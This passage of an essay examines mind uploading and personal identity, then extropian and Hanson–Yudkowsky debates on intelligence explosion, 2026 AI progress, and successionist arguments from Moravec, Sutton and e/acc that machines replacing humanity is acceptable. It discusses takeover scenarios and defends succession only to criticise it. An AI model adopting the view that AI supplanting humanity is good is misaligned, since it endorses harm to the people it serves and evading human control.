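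She took the argument further in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, using Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* in a passage that Nautilus published. In the novel, Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer him to an android body. After the scan he is still lying in the tube, still ill, and realises that the cured Jake is another person. Schneider concluded that the right pattern may be necessary for being Jake but isn't sufficient, and suggested also requiring continuity in space and time. The man in the tube follows an unbroken path from the laboratory to his exile on the moon, while the android could be Jake only if Jake had jumped instantly from one place to another. Under this requirement, customers who upload are buying a replacement for themselves.

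A patternist can answer that the scene leaves out the android's point of view. The android also remembers lying down in the tube, and is presumably delighted to wake up cured. Walker challenged any rule of this kind more directly, by supposing we discovered that aliens vaporise everyone's body each night and beam down an exact replica before morning. By Schneider's rule, nobody would be more than a day old. Walker expected that people would go on looking after their children and using their driving licences. This wouldn't prove that they had survived, but it would show how much ordinary belief the rule overturns.

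The amendment also allows at least one kind of uploading, although Schneider wrote that it would rule out every kind. If surgeons replaced a patient's neurons with circuits one at a time inside the skull, the patient would trace an unbroken path throughout. To exclude that procedure, Schneider would need a separate requirement about what a person is made of.

These are the verdicts of the different theories on three cases:

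| Theory | One upload, brain destroyed | Two uploads, brain destroyed | One upload, brain unharmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-branching condition | O survives as the upload | O dies | O dies |
| Closest continuer | O survives as the upload | O dies, because the uploads tie | O survives in the old body |
| Types and tokens | The type survives and the token dies | The type survives twice and the token dies | The token survives in the old body, and the upload shares its type |
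| Branching identity | O survives as the upload | O survives as both | O survives as both |
| Lewis's stages | O survives as the upload | There were two people, and each survives as one upload | There were two people, one now in the body and one in the computer |
| Continuity in space and time | O dies | O dies | O survives in the old body |

### Telegrams and souls

Olson thought the puzzles about copies came from a deeper problem. He held that people are material things, either living organisms or perhaps brains, and that a material thing can replace all its matter gradually but not all at once. Nobody can send a stone, a shoe or a dog by telegraph. When a scanner destroys a brain and transmits a description, nothing explains how the person gets into the computer.

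He illustrated the difficulty with two imaginary clubs that each own a scan of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British club wants to question a replica, to spare Wittgenstein himself the ordeal, while the Austrian club wants to bring back the real man. Both load the same information into the same kind of computer, so patternists have to say that they get the same result, even though a replica and an original are surely different things.

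Patternists might reply that Olson chose examples that favor his view, since a telegraph can transmit a poem. Olson answered that a pattern in this sense is abstract, like a shape or a number, and abstract things don't do anything. If someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change, but the square doesn't become circular. People do change, as when they fall asleep and wake up, so Olson concluded that they can't be abstract patterns.

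A patternist can say instead that a person is a particular running process. This is much more plausible, because a process in a brain can think and an abstract pattern, such as a poem, can't. But it gives up the feature that made patterns attractive, which is that an abstract pattern can be in two places. It isn't obvious that a process in a brain could continue in another machine, because copying it might only start a similar process there.

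Patrick Hopkins, a philosopher who said he would love to upload, argued at a transhumanist conference in 2010 that the idea of uploading relied on a hidden belief in souls. According to The New Atlantis (2010), he noted that people speak of the mind as being "in" a brain, as something they can "move", and as an object that fits one container or another. Hopkins thought that only religious theories of mind justified such talk. Gubrud, a physicist who had been making similar points to transhumanists for years, wrote that Moravec's "pattern" was a stand-in for "soul".

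People talk about moving a file between computers, although the second machine writes a new copy and the first erases its own, and nobody takes this to mean that they think files have souls. A patternist can likewise drop the metaphors and say that one process stops and another, which the first one caused, carries on its memories and plans. Hopkins's charge is fair only against people who expect something to move from one process to the other. But the plain description is less comforting, because it fits A and B equally well. In a reply to Gubrud on the IEET website, a defender of transhumanism noted that the movement doesn't need uploading to succeed, and that Hopkins himself was a transhumanist.

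### The dilemma of 2024

Weir's paper in the journal *Philosophy* was about the reasons transhumanists give for wanting to upload. When they describe death as a catastrophe and a posthuman future as a prize, they appeal to people's deep concern for their own survival. Weir argued that this concern makes sense only if identity is an all-or-nothing fact beyond any facts about minds and bodies. But when transhumanists explain why an upload would be the same person, they say that identity is just psychological or physical continuity.

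Parfit argued that if identity is only continuity, it can't matter very much. Continuity comes in degrees, and people have to decide how much of it to require. That decision is partly arbitrary, so it would be strange for life and death to depend on it. There may be no definite answer to whether England was the same nation after 1066, and on Parfit's view there may be none to whether someone with half a new brain is the same person.

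The philosopher Ernest Sosa thought Parfit had reasoned in the wrong direction. Someone who loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces should come to value such solids, rather than stop loving cubes. In the same way, people who value survival and discover that it consists of continuity should value continuity. Weir replied that a person who treasures amethyst because they believe it magically prevents drunkenness, and then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz, can reasonably lose interest in it.

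Which comparison is better depends on whether people care about survival because they believe in something like a soul. Weir offers little evidence that this is why they care, and many people who have never believed in souls still try to avoid dying.

Patternists can also reply that if Parfit is right, living until next week is only a matter of continuity too, so uploading might be as good as ordinary survival. That is the relevant comparison for somebody who is dying. Weir answered that uploading would then no longer be urgent, since death would also be less bad than transhumanists claim. He added that anyone who values continuity should prefer modest changes that preserve as much of it as possible, which is awkward for people who hope to become superintelligent. More's view that concern for a future self can exceed connectedness partly answers this second objection.

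### Why Chalmers prefers to upload slowly

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, took the worry about copies seriously but thought he could weaken it. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes a case in which surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. Dave₀ is the man before the operation, and Dave₁₀₀ has no biological brain left.

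Dave₁ = Dave₀, Dave₂ = Dave₁, and so on up to Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₉₉. Therefore Dave₁₀₀ = Dave₀.

Transitivity, which caused trouble for patternism in the case of two copies, supports it here. The procedure resembles Moravec's layer-by-layer operation, but Chalmers added an argument from consciousness. If Dave stays awake, and replacing a few neurons at a time never interrupts his experience, then a single stream of consciousness runs from start to finish. Chalmers considered this a very strong reason to think that the same person was there throughout.

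Chalmers then imagined speeding up the process. If Dave survives it over years, he should survive it over hours, then minutes, then seconds. The limit is replacing the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. Chalmers was less sure of this last step, because the partly replaced brains in between might be what passes identity along. Similarly, a ship stays the same ship if carpenters replace its planks a few at a time, while a new ship built from the same plans would be a different one. He leaned towards optimism about instant uploading but said he would hesitate before trying it, whereas he would be happy to upload gradually.

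Weir objected that he could probably survive with a Lego brick in place of 1% of his brain, but not with a head full of Lego. Unlike bricks, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the missing neurons, but Weir's point was that this helps only if preserving a brain's function preserves the person, which is the question at issue. The comparison is a little unfair, because a brain being replaced with Lego would lose consciousness well before the process ended, and Chalmers's argument requires consciousness to last. A more serious objection, which Weir took from Joseph Corabi and Schneider, is that an unbroken stream of experience might belong to one person at the start and to another by the end.

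Olson agreed that a gradual upload makes it much harder to construct a case with two rival survivors. But surgeons could keep the removed tissue alive and reassemble it in another skull, and there would be two candidates again.

There is also a practical reason to prefer the slow method. Someone who doesn't know which theory of identity is true should choose the procedure that would be death under the fewest theories. Gradual replacement inside the skull passes Schneider's test and keeps some of the old matter at each step. But if a person is a living organism, they still would not survive it, because the brain has no living tissue left by the end.

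### What philosophers think, and whether anyone could find out

Chalmers reported that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives teleportation with new matter, and 31% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. The survey had no question about uploading.

An upload raises doubts that a teleported human doesn't. Hauskeller, for example, saw little reason to expect that a functional copy of a brain would have similar experiences, or any at all, and even less reason to think it would be the same self. Support for the view that a person would survive uploading may therefore be lower than the teleporter figures suggest.

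The 2009 answers followed people's theories fairly closely:

| View of personal identity | Share of all respondents | Survival | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| A further fact beyond mind and body | 12% | 33% | 47% |

A poll like this can show that transhumanists have no consensus to rely on and that Parfit's influence hasn't settled the matter. It can also show where people have trouble accepting what their own theory implies. More than a fifth of those who favoured a psychological view still thought the teleporter would kill them. But the poll can't show who is right. Expert opinion is good evidence when the experts have made predictions that others could check, as weather forecasters have, and no philosopher's prediction about teleporters has ever been tested.

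Asking the upload wouldn't help either, since a survivor and a perfect replica would give the same answer. In terms of probability, if S is "the original survived" and R is "the upload reports surviving", then

P(R | S) = P(R | not S) = 1, so P(S | R) = P(S).

Someone who gave survival a 30% chance beforehand should still give it 30% after hearing the upload report that it survived. The upload knows no more than its listeners, because it would feel that it had survived whether or not the original person had. Failing to notice a death also doesn't show that the person survived. Gubrud observed that a nearby bomb can kill someone before they notice, because it can destroy a brain faster than its neurons can signal.

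Tests might show that uploads forget things or have different values, and so are not perfect copies. If scientists learned which physical systems are conscious, they might rule uploads out altogether. But suppose an upload passes every test. If Parfit is right, there is nothing left to discover, and the remaining question is how to use the words "same person". If identity is a further fact, no instrument could detect it. Some transhumanists have hoped that a superintelligence would find the answer, but Weir saw no reason to expect this, because more computing power would not provide data about souls.

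Society might have to choose a rule anyway. Chalmers expected most people to accept that gradual uploads survive the process once their own friends and relatives had been through it. Weir noted that they would react the same way to a convincing replacement. Walker thought the law should treat replicas as the same people for practical reasons. Otherwise, a philosopher looking for a job could bomb a conference of rivals and step into a replicator, and the replica could apply for the vacancies as a new person, legally innocent of the bombing.

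### Language models, which people copy every day

Nobody has uploaded a human being, but companies routinely run many copies of a language model. They load the same weights, the numbers set during training, onto many machines and run many conversations at once. A user who types "you" to a chatbot could be addressing the weights, one of the machines, or something that exists only in that conversation.

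In his 2025 paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argued that what we talk to is best understood as a virtual entity belonging to one thread of conversation and its memory. He called this entity a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". He compared the arrangement to the television series *Severance*, in which surgery leaves one body with two separate streams of memory, one for work and one for home.

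There are good reasons not to identify the "you" with the machine. The podcast episode *When we talk to AI, what are we talking to?* explains, in its summary of Chalmers's view, that current models run on distributed cloud infrastructure, so different machines may produce successive replies without the user noticing. Identifying the "you" with the weights has a different drawback, since thousands of conversations would all involve the same "you" even though no information passes between them.

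Chalmers's proposal resembles a psychological theory of personal identity, with memory linking the entity over time, and it faces the same problem with copies. In many chatbots, a user can return to an earlier message and send a different one. This creates two conversations with the same beginning. Each has an equal claim to continue the original, and there is no surviving body to distinguish them. Under a no-branching condition, the original entity ended when the conversation branched. By Lewis's method of counting, there were two entities all along. A service might also switch to a different model halfway through a conversation, keeping the memory but changing the dispositions. More, who thought that philosophers overrated memory, would have had reason to doubt that the same entity was still there.

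Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complained that Chalmers concentrated on the mechanics and left out phenomenology, meaning what it is like, if anything, to be the system. That is a real gap, although one can count the candidates before asking whether any of them has experiences. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, had earlier called the search for an entity a category error, because the model just works its way through a text. Shanahan has described conversational systems as playing many characters at once, so even one thread might contain more than one candidate.

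The essay *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Consciousness* places any consciousness in whatever produces the text, not in the chat window. If the model as a whole produces it, deleting a conversation might be like making someone forget an afternoon. If Chalmers is right about threads, deleting the conversation would end the only entity the user had been talking to.

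## The extropian case for gradual, decentralised progress towards superhuman minds

Max More worked so hard on the question of survival because he expected people, himself included, to change enormously. He hoped for a future in which many superhuman minds would be former humans who had improved themselves step by step. No one would direct the process. People, companies and machines would compete and trade, and every improvement would have to spread through a society that adopts new things slowly.

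He set out much of this case in 1998, in a discussion of Vernor Vinge's singularity. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he had invited 34 people to comment because conversations on the subject rarely stayed on one point long enough to examine it. Thirteen people commented, Vinge replied, and the discussion moved to the extropians' mailing list for two weeks in September. The anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted some of the comments under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

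### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More disputed the assumptions that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would change within a few weeks of the first greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge quoted both assumptions in his reply.

More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, and he agreed that they could then make it run faster. But he argued that speed alone would not produce a much better mind, since a dog that thought a thousand times faster still could not play chess. He also pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and have not made themselves much smarter. Without better ideas about what intelligence is, he thought, large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

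This is the weaker half of his case. Programmers can copy software, edit it and test a change on a duplicate first, which human researchers can't do with their own brains. Humans' slow progress at improving themselves is therefore poor evidence about how quickly an AI could be improved.

His doubts about the second assumption are more persuasive. A superintelligence that appeared tomorrow would need money, materials and the cooperation of others to change the world, and it would have to wait for the results of experiments. It would mostly work at the pace of the organisations around it. More's example was the computer, which businesses used for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to redesign the way they worked. He expected a surge in progress rather than a singularity, and thought superhuman ability would most likely come from closer integration of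 people and machines, in which case many people would soon have it.

All of this depends on the superintelligence needing slower partners. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on people. More had partly allowed for this by making an exception for a world that already had advanced robotics and nanotechnology.

Anders Sandberg thought the first owner of a new technology could use it to gain power over everyone else only if the owner was far enough ahead to stop any rival, able to detect rivals in time, and willing to act even if desperate groups struck back. The United States had nuclear weapons first and could not do this. Sandberg also expected any advanced project to need specialists from many fields, which would make it hard for a small group to get far ahead of the world in everything.

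Vinge still expected a very fast transition, although he hoped for a slow one, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer". He most feared a fast transition during an arms race between two states that each believed the first to build a superintelligence would win permanently. Competition would make the outcome worse in that case, so More's case for many competing agents is stronger when they compete for customers than when they race for a prize that only one can win.

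### Would people understand superhuman minds?

Vinge also claimed that superhuman minds would make progress much harder to understand. People often defended this claim by comparing humans to insects, which understand nothing about human society. Finney (1998) thought the comparison supported a more hopeful conclusion.

An insect probably doesn't understand anything, so Finney asked instead whether its built-in model of the world works when humans are part of that world. It often does. A butterfly flees from large animals, and since some humans try to catch butterflies, it is right to flee from humans too. Lice, fleas and cockroaches do well around humans without knowing anything about art or law. Similarly, people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without following their thoughts. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might work this way.

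The argument refutes the claim that nobody can know anything about life after a singularity, a claim that Hanson complained had stopped many clever people from thinking about the subject. But being able to make some predictions doesn't make people safe. Butterflies could be right about every human they meet and still die out because of a decision they could never have predicted, such as one to spray insecticide or drain a marsh.

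Michael Lorrey, another list member, thought the problem would never arise for those who kept up. People who improved their own minds would also see further ahead, so the singularity would recede in front of them like a horizon. Vinge replied that this assumes they would remain the same people throughout. He compared the change to an embryo growing into a child. In a sense, the embryo has merely been enhanced, but it would be odd to say it had kept up. Lorrey's optimism therefore depends on something like More's theory of survival, in which a person can survive very large changes.

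### Hanson's doubts about explosive growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) examined what would have to happen in an economy for growth to become explosive. He began with the fact that investment projects differ in quality. Investors fund the best ones first and stop when the worst project they fund is barely worth the money. A brilliant new technology that improves a few projects does not change that worst project, so it has little effect on how fast the whole economy grows.

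The brilliant projects' high profits don't raise growth either. When investors see a very profitable opportunity coming, they race to be first, and they use up most of the extra profit by starting earlier and spending more than they otherwise would.

Bottlenecks are the other obstacle. Production needs land, energy, machines, trained people, legal approval and much else, and a huge improvement in one of these usually improves the result only slightly. Hanson noted that if generating electricity became almost free, consumers would still pay most of what they pay now, because most of the price is for delivering it.

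He put the argument into a small model. Let *s* be the share of capital that people use to make more capital, and *A* the return on the worst project they fund. Investors keep only a fraction *i* of the return, since others copy their ideas. With *p* for people's impatience, *n* for population growth and a standard assumption about risk, the return has to satisfy

A = (p − n) / (i − s).

Hanson used 3% for *p*, 1.4% for *n* and, somewhat arbitrarily, 50% for *i*. The first row below is his estimate for 1995, and the others follow from the same equation.

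| Share of capital saved (s) | Return needed on the worst funded project (A) | Growth of the whole economy (s × A) |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% |
| 45% | 32% | 14% |
| 49% | 160% | 78% |

Explosive growth is therefore possible, but only if even the worst project that gets funded becomes enormously profitable. A technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital at once to do that, and Hanson knew of none that had. He extrapolated the historical rise in saving and estimated that very fast growth would begin around 2150, but stressed that this was uncertain because he did not know *i*.

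Hanson's model has a gap on AI. He assumed that labour, skill and research all remain scarce in the usual way, but a machine that could replace any worker might be the broad technology he was asking for. He allowed for this by challenging enthusiasts to explain in standard economic terms why their technology would meet his conditions.

On the mailing list he pressed Yudkowsky on a specific calculation. The posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) include Yudkowsky's scenario, in which computers as capable as humans take over the work of making computers faster. They need two years to double their own speed. At the new speed, the next two years' worth of work takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

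2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which computing power is infinite. Hanson objected that the number of people doing hardware research had grown a great deal over fifty years without shortening the doubling time in proportion. If twice as many people worked on it next year, he did not think anyone would expect hardware to improve twice as fast.

Yudkowsky answered that the calculation was only an illustration and did not describe a plausible situation. His real argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, there is positive feedback, because the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made. He added that with computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project, he could probably build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

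### One project against the rest of the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky took up the argument again in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky had stopped cheering for superintelligence and now feared that the first one would have the wrong goals. This made the speed of the change much more important, because if one project could grow from something small to more powerful than the rest of the world combined before anyone reacted, its goals would determine the future.

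Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that was looking for investors. It planned to make tools that help to make better tools, keep the best ones for itself, and improve so quickly that it took over much of the economy. Hanson thought sensible investors would refuse, because people have always used tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a loop, as a normal part of economic growth. Occasionally a group of tools improves together especially fast, but the easy improvements soon run out. He counted at most three such bursts in history that had much effect on the world as a whole.

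Even the Industrial Revolution did not leave one firm or town in charge. Britain industrialised first, but other countries copied its machines, hired its engineers and bought its goods. Hanson expected AI developers to leak ideas, trade and copy one another in the same way, which would keep their capabilities fairly close.

Hanson nevertheless estimated that another transition like the agricultural and industrial revolutions would speed up growth between 60 and 250 times, so that the world economy would double in a week to a month (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Dividing his starting doubling time of 15 years by those numbers gives about three weeks to three months. Either rate is far faster than anything More described, but Hanson rejected the idea that a single project would produce such growth while everyone else made no progress.

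Yudkowsky thought that tool companies were a bad guide. In all of Hanson's examples, an unchanged human brain had done the inventing, and better tools had only helped it. An AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the inventor. He also doubted that rival projects could easily share their gains, because two AIs built on different principles might be unable to use each other's improvements, and the leading project could then stay ahead.

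He compared self-improvement to a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. Everything depends on how many further splits each one causes. Suppose that each improvement to an AI makes *k* further improvements of the same size possible. If *k* is 0.8, the first leads to

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5

improvements in total, and then the process stops. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round is already more than a hundred times as large as the first, and the rounds go on growing. A small difference in *k* separates a useful boost from an explosion.

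Much of the disagreement was therefore about what kind of discoveries AI progress depends on. On the list in 1998, Hanson described Yudkowsky's view as "a few big wins", whereas he himself expected lots of little insights that take years of reading and experience to collect. One team might make all the discoveries if only a few deep ones are needed. But if intelligence is mostly a great mass of detail, no team can collect it alone, and *k* is likely to fall as the easy discoveries run out.

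Thorstad (2022) later sided with the sceptics, at least about speed, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the leading philosophical defences of an intelligence explosion rest on implausible assumptions about growth.

### The brakes in 2025

More returned to the subject in a series of essays on his Substack, Extropic Thoughts. He published "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August.

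The June essay largely repeated his conclusion of 1998 and described in more detail what slows progress. Companies are slow to replace equipment and business models that still work, as they were with electricity and the personal computer. Their internal incentives can also slow adoption. A shared customer database is useful only if sales staff enter their leads, which they are unlikely to do if they expect colleagues to steal them. Governments regulate differently between countries, and many people distrust new technology or just dislike change.

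Regulation is a slightly odd item on this list, since More devised the proactionary principle to keep governments from holding back technology. Here he was counting on them to help make the future gradual. The two positions are consistent, because he could expect regulation to slow technology without wanting governments to regulate. But anyone who finds a gradual future reassuring should be careful about removing the things that make it gradual.

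In August More asked whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion. A reader doubted that change was accelerating at all, and pointed out that American productivity grew by 110% between 1950 and 1985 (about 2.1% a year) but only 79% between 1985 and 2020 (about 1.7% a year). In a reply that seems to be his, More agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth, and said that AI might change this but had so far shown no sign of doing so. He also noted that many believers in a singularity expect a sudden break in the trend, which past productivity figures can't rule out.

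Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI develops quickly, people will have to settle important questions in far less time than their institutions were designed for. Max More assumed that slow institutions would slow the whole process down, but they are a danger if they slow only the response to AI.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

AI has improved very fast since those essays. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is how long they take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time from other groups are closer to four months.

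In a January 2026 debate, More said that language models were reaching their limits, but results since then count against this. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best AI system scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September under the foundation's standard conditions. More could still be right that language models will never reach general intelligence by themselves, but their abilities did not level off in 2026.

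AI progress is fast, but it is not yet an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that the best score began to rise about 90% faster in 2024. Since then it has risen at a roughly constant rate of 14 or 15 points a year. If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, the rate would probably have kept increasing, unless the remaining improvements were also getting harder to find.

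AI companies report that their models do a growing share of their research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, while people still set the priorities.

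Outsiders have found less. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

None of these figures gives a value for *k*. An AI could lead a quarter of a company's research yet speed it up only a little, if the researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run or for more chips. To estimate *k*, someone would have to measure how much faster the research now goes and how much harder each new improvement is to find. Until someone does, the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky about self-improvement remains open.

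The brakes More described are easier to see. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found increases of up to 180% in programmers' coding activity with AI, but only 30% in software releases, and no matching rise in downloads. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, more large firms were using AI agents widely than a year before, but the share of firms reporting any effect on their earnings stayed at 37%. This closely matches what More predicted from the history of the office computer.

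But these brakes act mostly on customers. An AI company that uses its own model to design the next one doesn't have to win over sales staff or satisfy a foreign regulator before it starts. So AI development could speed up inside a few companies even while the brakes held in the wider economy, and no one could predict this from More's evidence.

Hanson's expectation that no project would pull far ahead has held up well so far. In early September 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, described many actors in many countries building the technology very quickly. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was unhappy about this because he thought commercial and geopolitical rivalry was drowning out the question of what AI might do to the species. His description is closer to Vinge's arms race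 than to More's open society. The competitors are also few and very large. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 investment plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, which most newcomers cannot match.

The least supported part of More's forecast is the one he cared about most, that people would themselves become superhuman. Machines have improved far faster than any method of enhancing the human brain. He might count a person who works with a capable AI as enhanced, and in a sense they are, but the company that runs the model can withdraw the enhancement at any time.

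## The case for machine minds as humanity's successors

Hans Moravec is the best-known source of the successor view, which holds that it would be acceptable or even good for machine minds to take humanity's place as its descendants. In the 1980s he expected machines to overtake people, and he did not think people should regret it.

### Moravec's forecast

In *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that people inherit both genes, which build their bodies, and culture, which gives them language, skills and knowledge. Culture once existed only in human brains, but libraries and computers now hold much of it. Moravec expected machines eventually to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and human DNA would be "out of a job". He called this future "postbiological" and wrote that its machines would have "usurped"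 the human race.

Moravec also estimated when computers would be powerful enough to match the human brain. Programs needed about a billion instructions a second to match the retina, and he multiplied this by 10,000 for the whole brain. The result was about a million times the power of a desktop computer in 1989. Since the cost of computing was falling a thousandfold every twenty years, a personal computer would reach that power in forty years.

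His other predicted dates had mixed success. He thought cheap general-purpose robots would be possible by about 2000, which was much too early. But he expected that by 2030 robot makers would be able to buy "superb intellectual capabilities" wholesale from the AI industry, and companies now buy access to language models in much this way. He didn't foresee that neural networks would provide these capabilities, because in 1989 he thought such networks were best at the kind of simple learning that slugs do.

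Moravec thought genetic engineering would not let people keep up with robots, because protein tolerates only a narrow range of temperatures and neurons are slow. He called an engineered superhuman "just a second-rate kind of robot" and said only "human chauvinists" would prefer one. Calling that preference chauvinism is a moral judgement rather than a forecast. The limits of protein may explain why humans would lose a competition with robots, but they can't show that wanting humans to continue is a prejudice. The title of Leithauser's early review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, described what Moravec was asking readers to give up.

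### Why uploaded people would not stay human

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, argued that uploading would not let people keep up with machines and remain human. The essay, which appeared in the March 1993 issue of *Extropy*, describes a distant future in which machines have turned most of the inhabited universe into a computer network. Uploaded people and AIs live there together and sell their work to pay for storage and computing time. Those who can't cover their costs shrink and disappear, or merge with others.

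Uploaded humans would be expensive to run. People deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, so an uploaded person would need a simulated body and surroundings. Moravec estimated that the mind would take less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage and allowed a thousand times more for the body and surroundings, or about 10¹⁸ bits in total. An AI of similar intelligence could do without most of this. If storage were the only cost, the rent for one human might therefore pay for about a thousand AIs. Humans would also waste effort turning every piece of data into something they could see or touch, and Moravec compared them to a person in a deep diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

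He expected this pressure to change people in stages:

1. They get rid of the simulated body and the parts of the mind that interpret its senses. A simpler program supplies only the sights and smells they would actually notice.
2. They are still slower than the AIs, so they buy programs from them to replace some of their own mental processes.
3. They continue until nothing in their thinking depends on ever having had a body.

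Moravec thought the resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

These steps resemble the robot surgeon's operation, except that the new parts work differently from the ones they replace, so they gradually destroy the pattern that the operation was supposed to preserve.

In May 2000 Hanson sent the extropians' list a passage in which Moravec stated as a general rule that "in the long run, survival requires change in directions not of your own choosing". That rule is a serious problem for Max More's ideal of self-transformation, which assumes that people choose the direction themselves.

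Uploaded people lose their humanity in Moravec's essay because they have to compete for every bit of storage. By his figures, however, there would be more than enough room for them to remain as they were, provided that some law or agreement guaranteed them a tiny share. He estimated that the solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms, so at 100 atoms per bit it could store 10⁵⁴ bits. Ten billion uploaded people, with their simulated bodies, would need only 10²⁸ bits.

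### The missing premise

The successor view has roughly this structure:

1. What matters about people is the pattern of their minds and culture, rather than the material that carries it.
2. Machines can carry such patterns.
3. So biology has no special claim to the future.
4. So people lose nothing important if machines take their place.

Someone who accepts the first two lines has good reason to accept the third, but the fourth doesn't follow unless the successors will actually carry the patterns people value. A hard disk can hold every book in a library, but destroying the library would still lose any book that hadn't been copied to the disk.

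Patternism gives no reason to expect that future machines will share human concerns. It even makes succession harder to justify. People who care mainly about ancestry could be content that humans built the machines, but a patternist would need more than that, because a machine that shares none of its makers' concerns would not continue them.

Moravec answered that machines would inherit human culture. Language models give this some support, since developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing. But a system can hold a detailed account of a value without sharing it, just as a historian can explain the code of honour behind duelling without accepting it. Besides, the competition described in *Pigs in Cyberspace* would presumably strip unprofitable human traits from AIs as well as from uploaded people.

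Moravec also expected the superminds to recreate human history in such detail that the people in it would live again. But he thought the superminds would be about as interested in human affairs as people are in bacteria, and that they might alter what they recreated. Their recreations are therefore a weak guarantee that anything people value would survive.

### Predicting, accepting and welcoming succession

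Some people who predict that machines will replace humanity are horrified by the prospect, including many advocates of AI safety. Others accept it because they think nobody can prevent it, or that humans have no right to. Some look forward to it. Writers on the subject often shift between these attitudes without giving a new reason.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, known for his work on reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" was inevitable. He reasoned that no government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

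Patel accepted all four steps. The last is the least secure, since the cleverest people don't run most countries, though a superintelligence might have a much larger advantage over everyone else. The first describes politics now, but governments might cooperate if they were frightened enough. Sutton's conclusion is also broad enough to include augmented humans, so More could have agreed with it.

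Even if succession is inevitable, that isn't a reason to be glad about it. Death has so far been inevitable for everyone, but the extropians didn't see that as a reason to accept it.

Sutton was also glad because he saw the creation of AI as a great transition in the history of the universe, comparable to the formation of stars or the origin of life. He argued that plants, animals and people can reproduce without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. But this doesn't describe current AI well, because developers train language models and then struggle to explain how they work.

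Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc) want technology to advance as fast as possible, and they base their optimism on physics. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) claimed that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy. They regarded life, intelligence and capitalism as increasingly effective ways of doing this, and wanted people to follow the "will of the universe". They had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and thought it self-centred to treat transhumanism as the only moral path.

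Jezos is the pseudonym of the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* mentions that his company is called Extropic. The name recalls the extropians, although they named themselves after an opposite of entropy, and in the e/acc notes producing entropy faster is an improvement.

A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The example seems to be a decisive objection to drawing moral advice from the physics. A tendency in nature may explain why something happens without giving anyone a reason to help it along. The objection doesn't affect the notes' separate argument that markets adapt to new technology better than planners do.

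Ben Goertzel's cosmism is less ruthless. In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), he made joy, growth and choice its central values. He expected some people to remain human while others grew into very different kinds of mind, so humanity could have descendants without disappearing.

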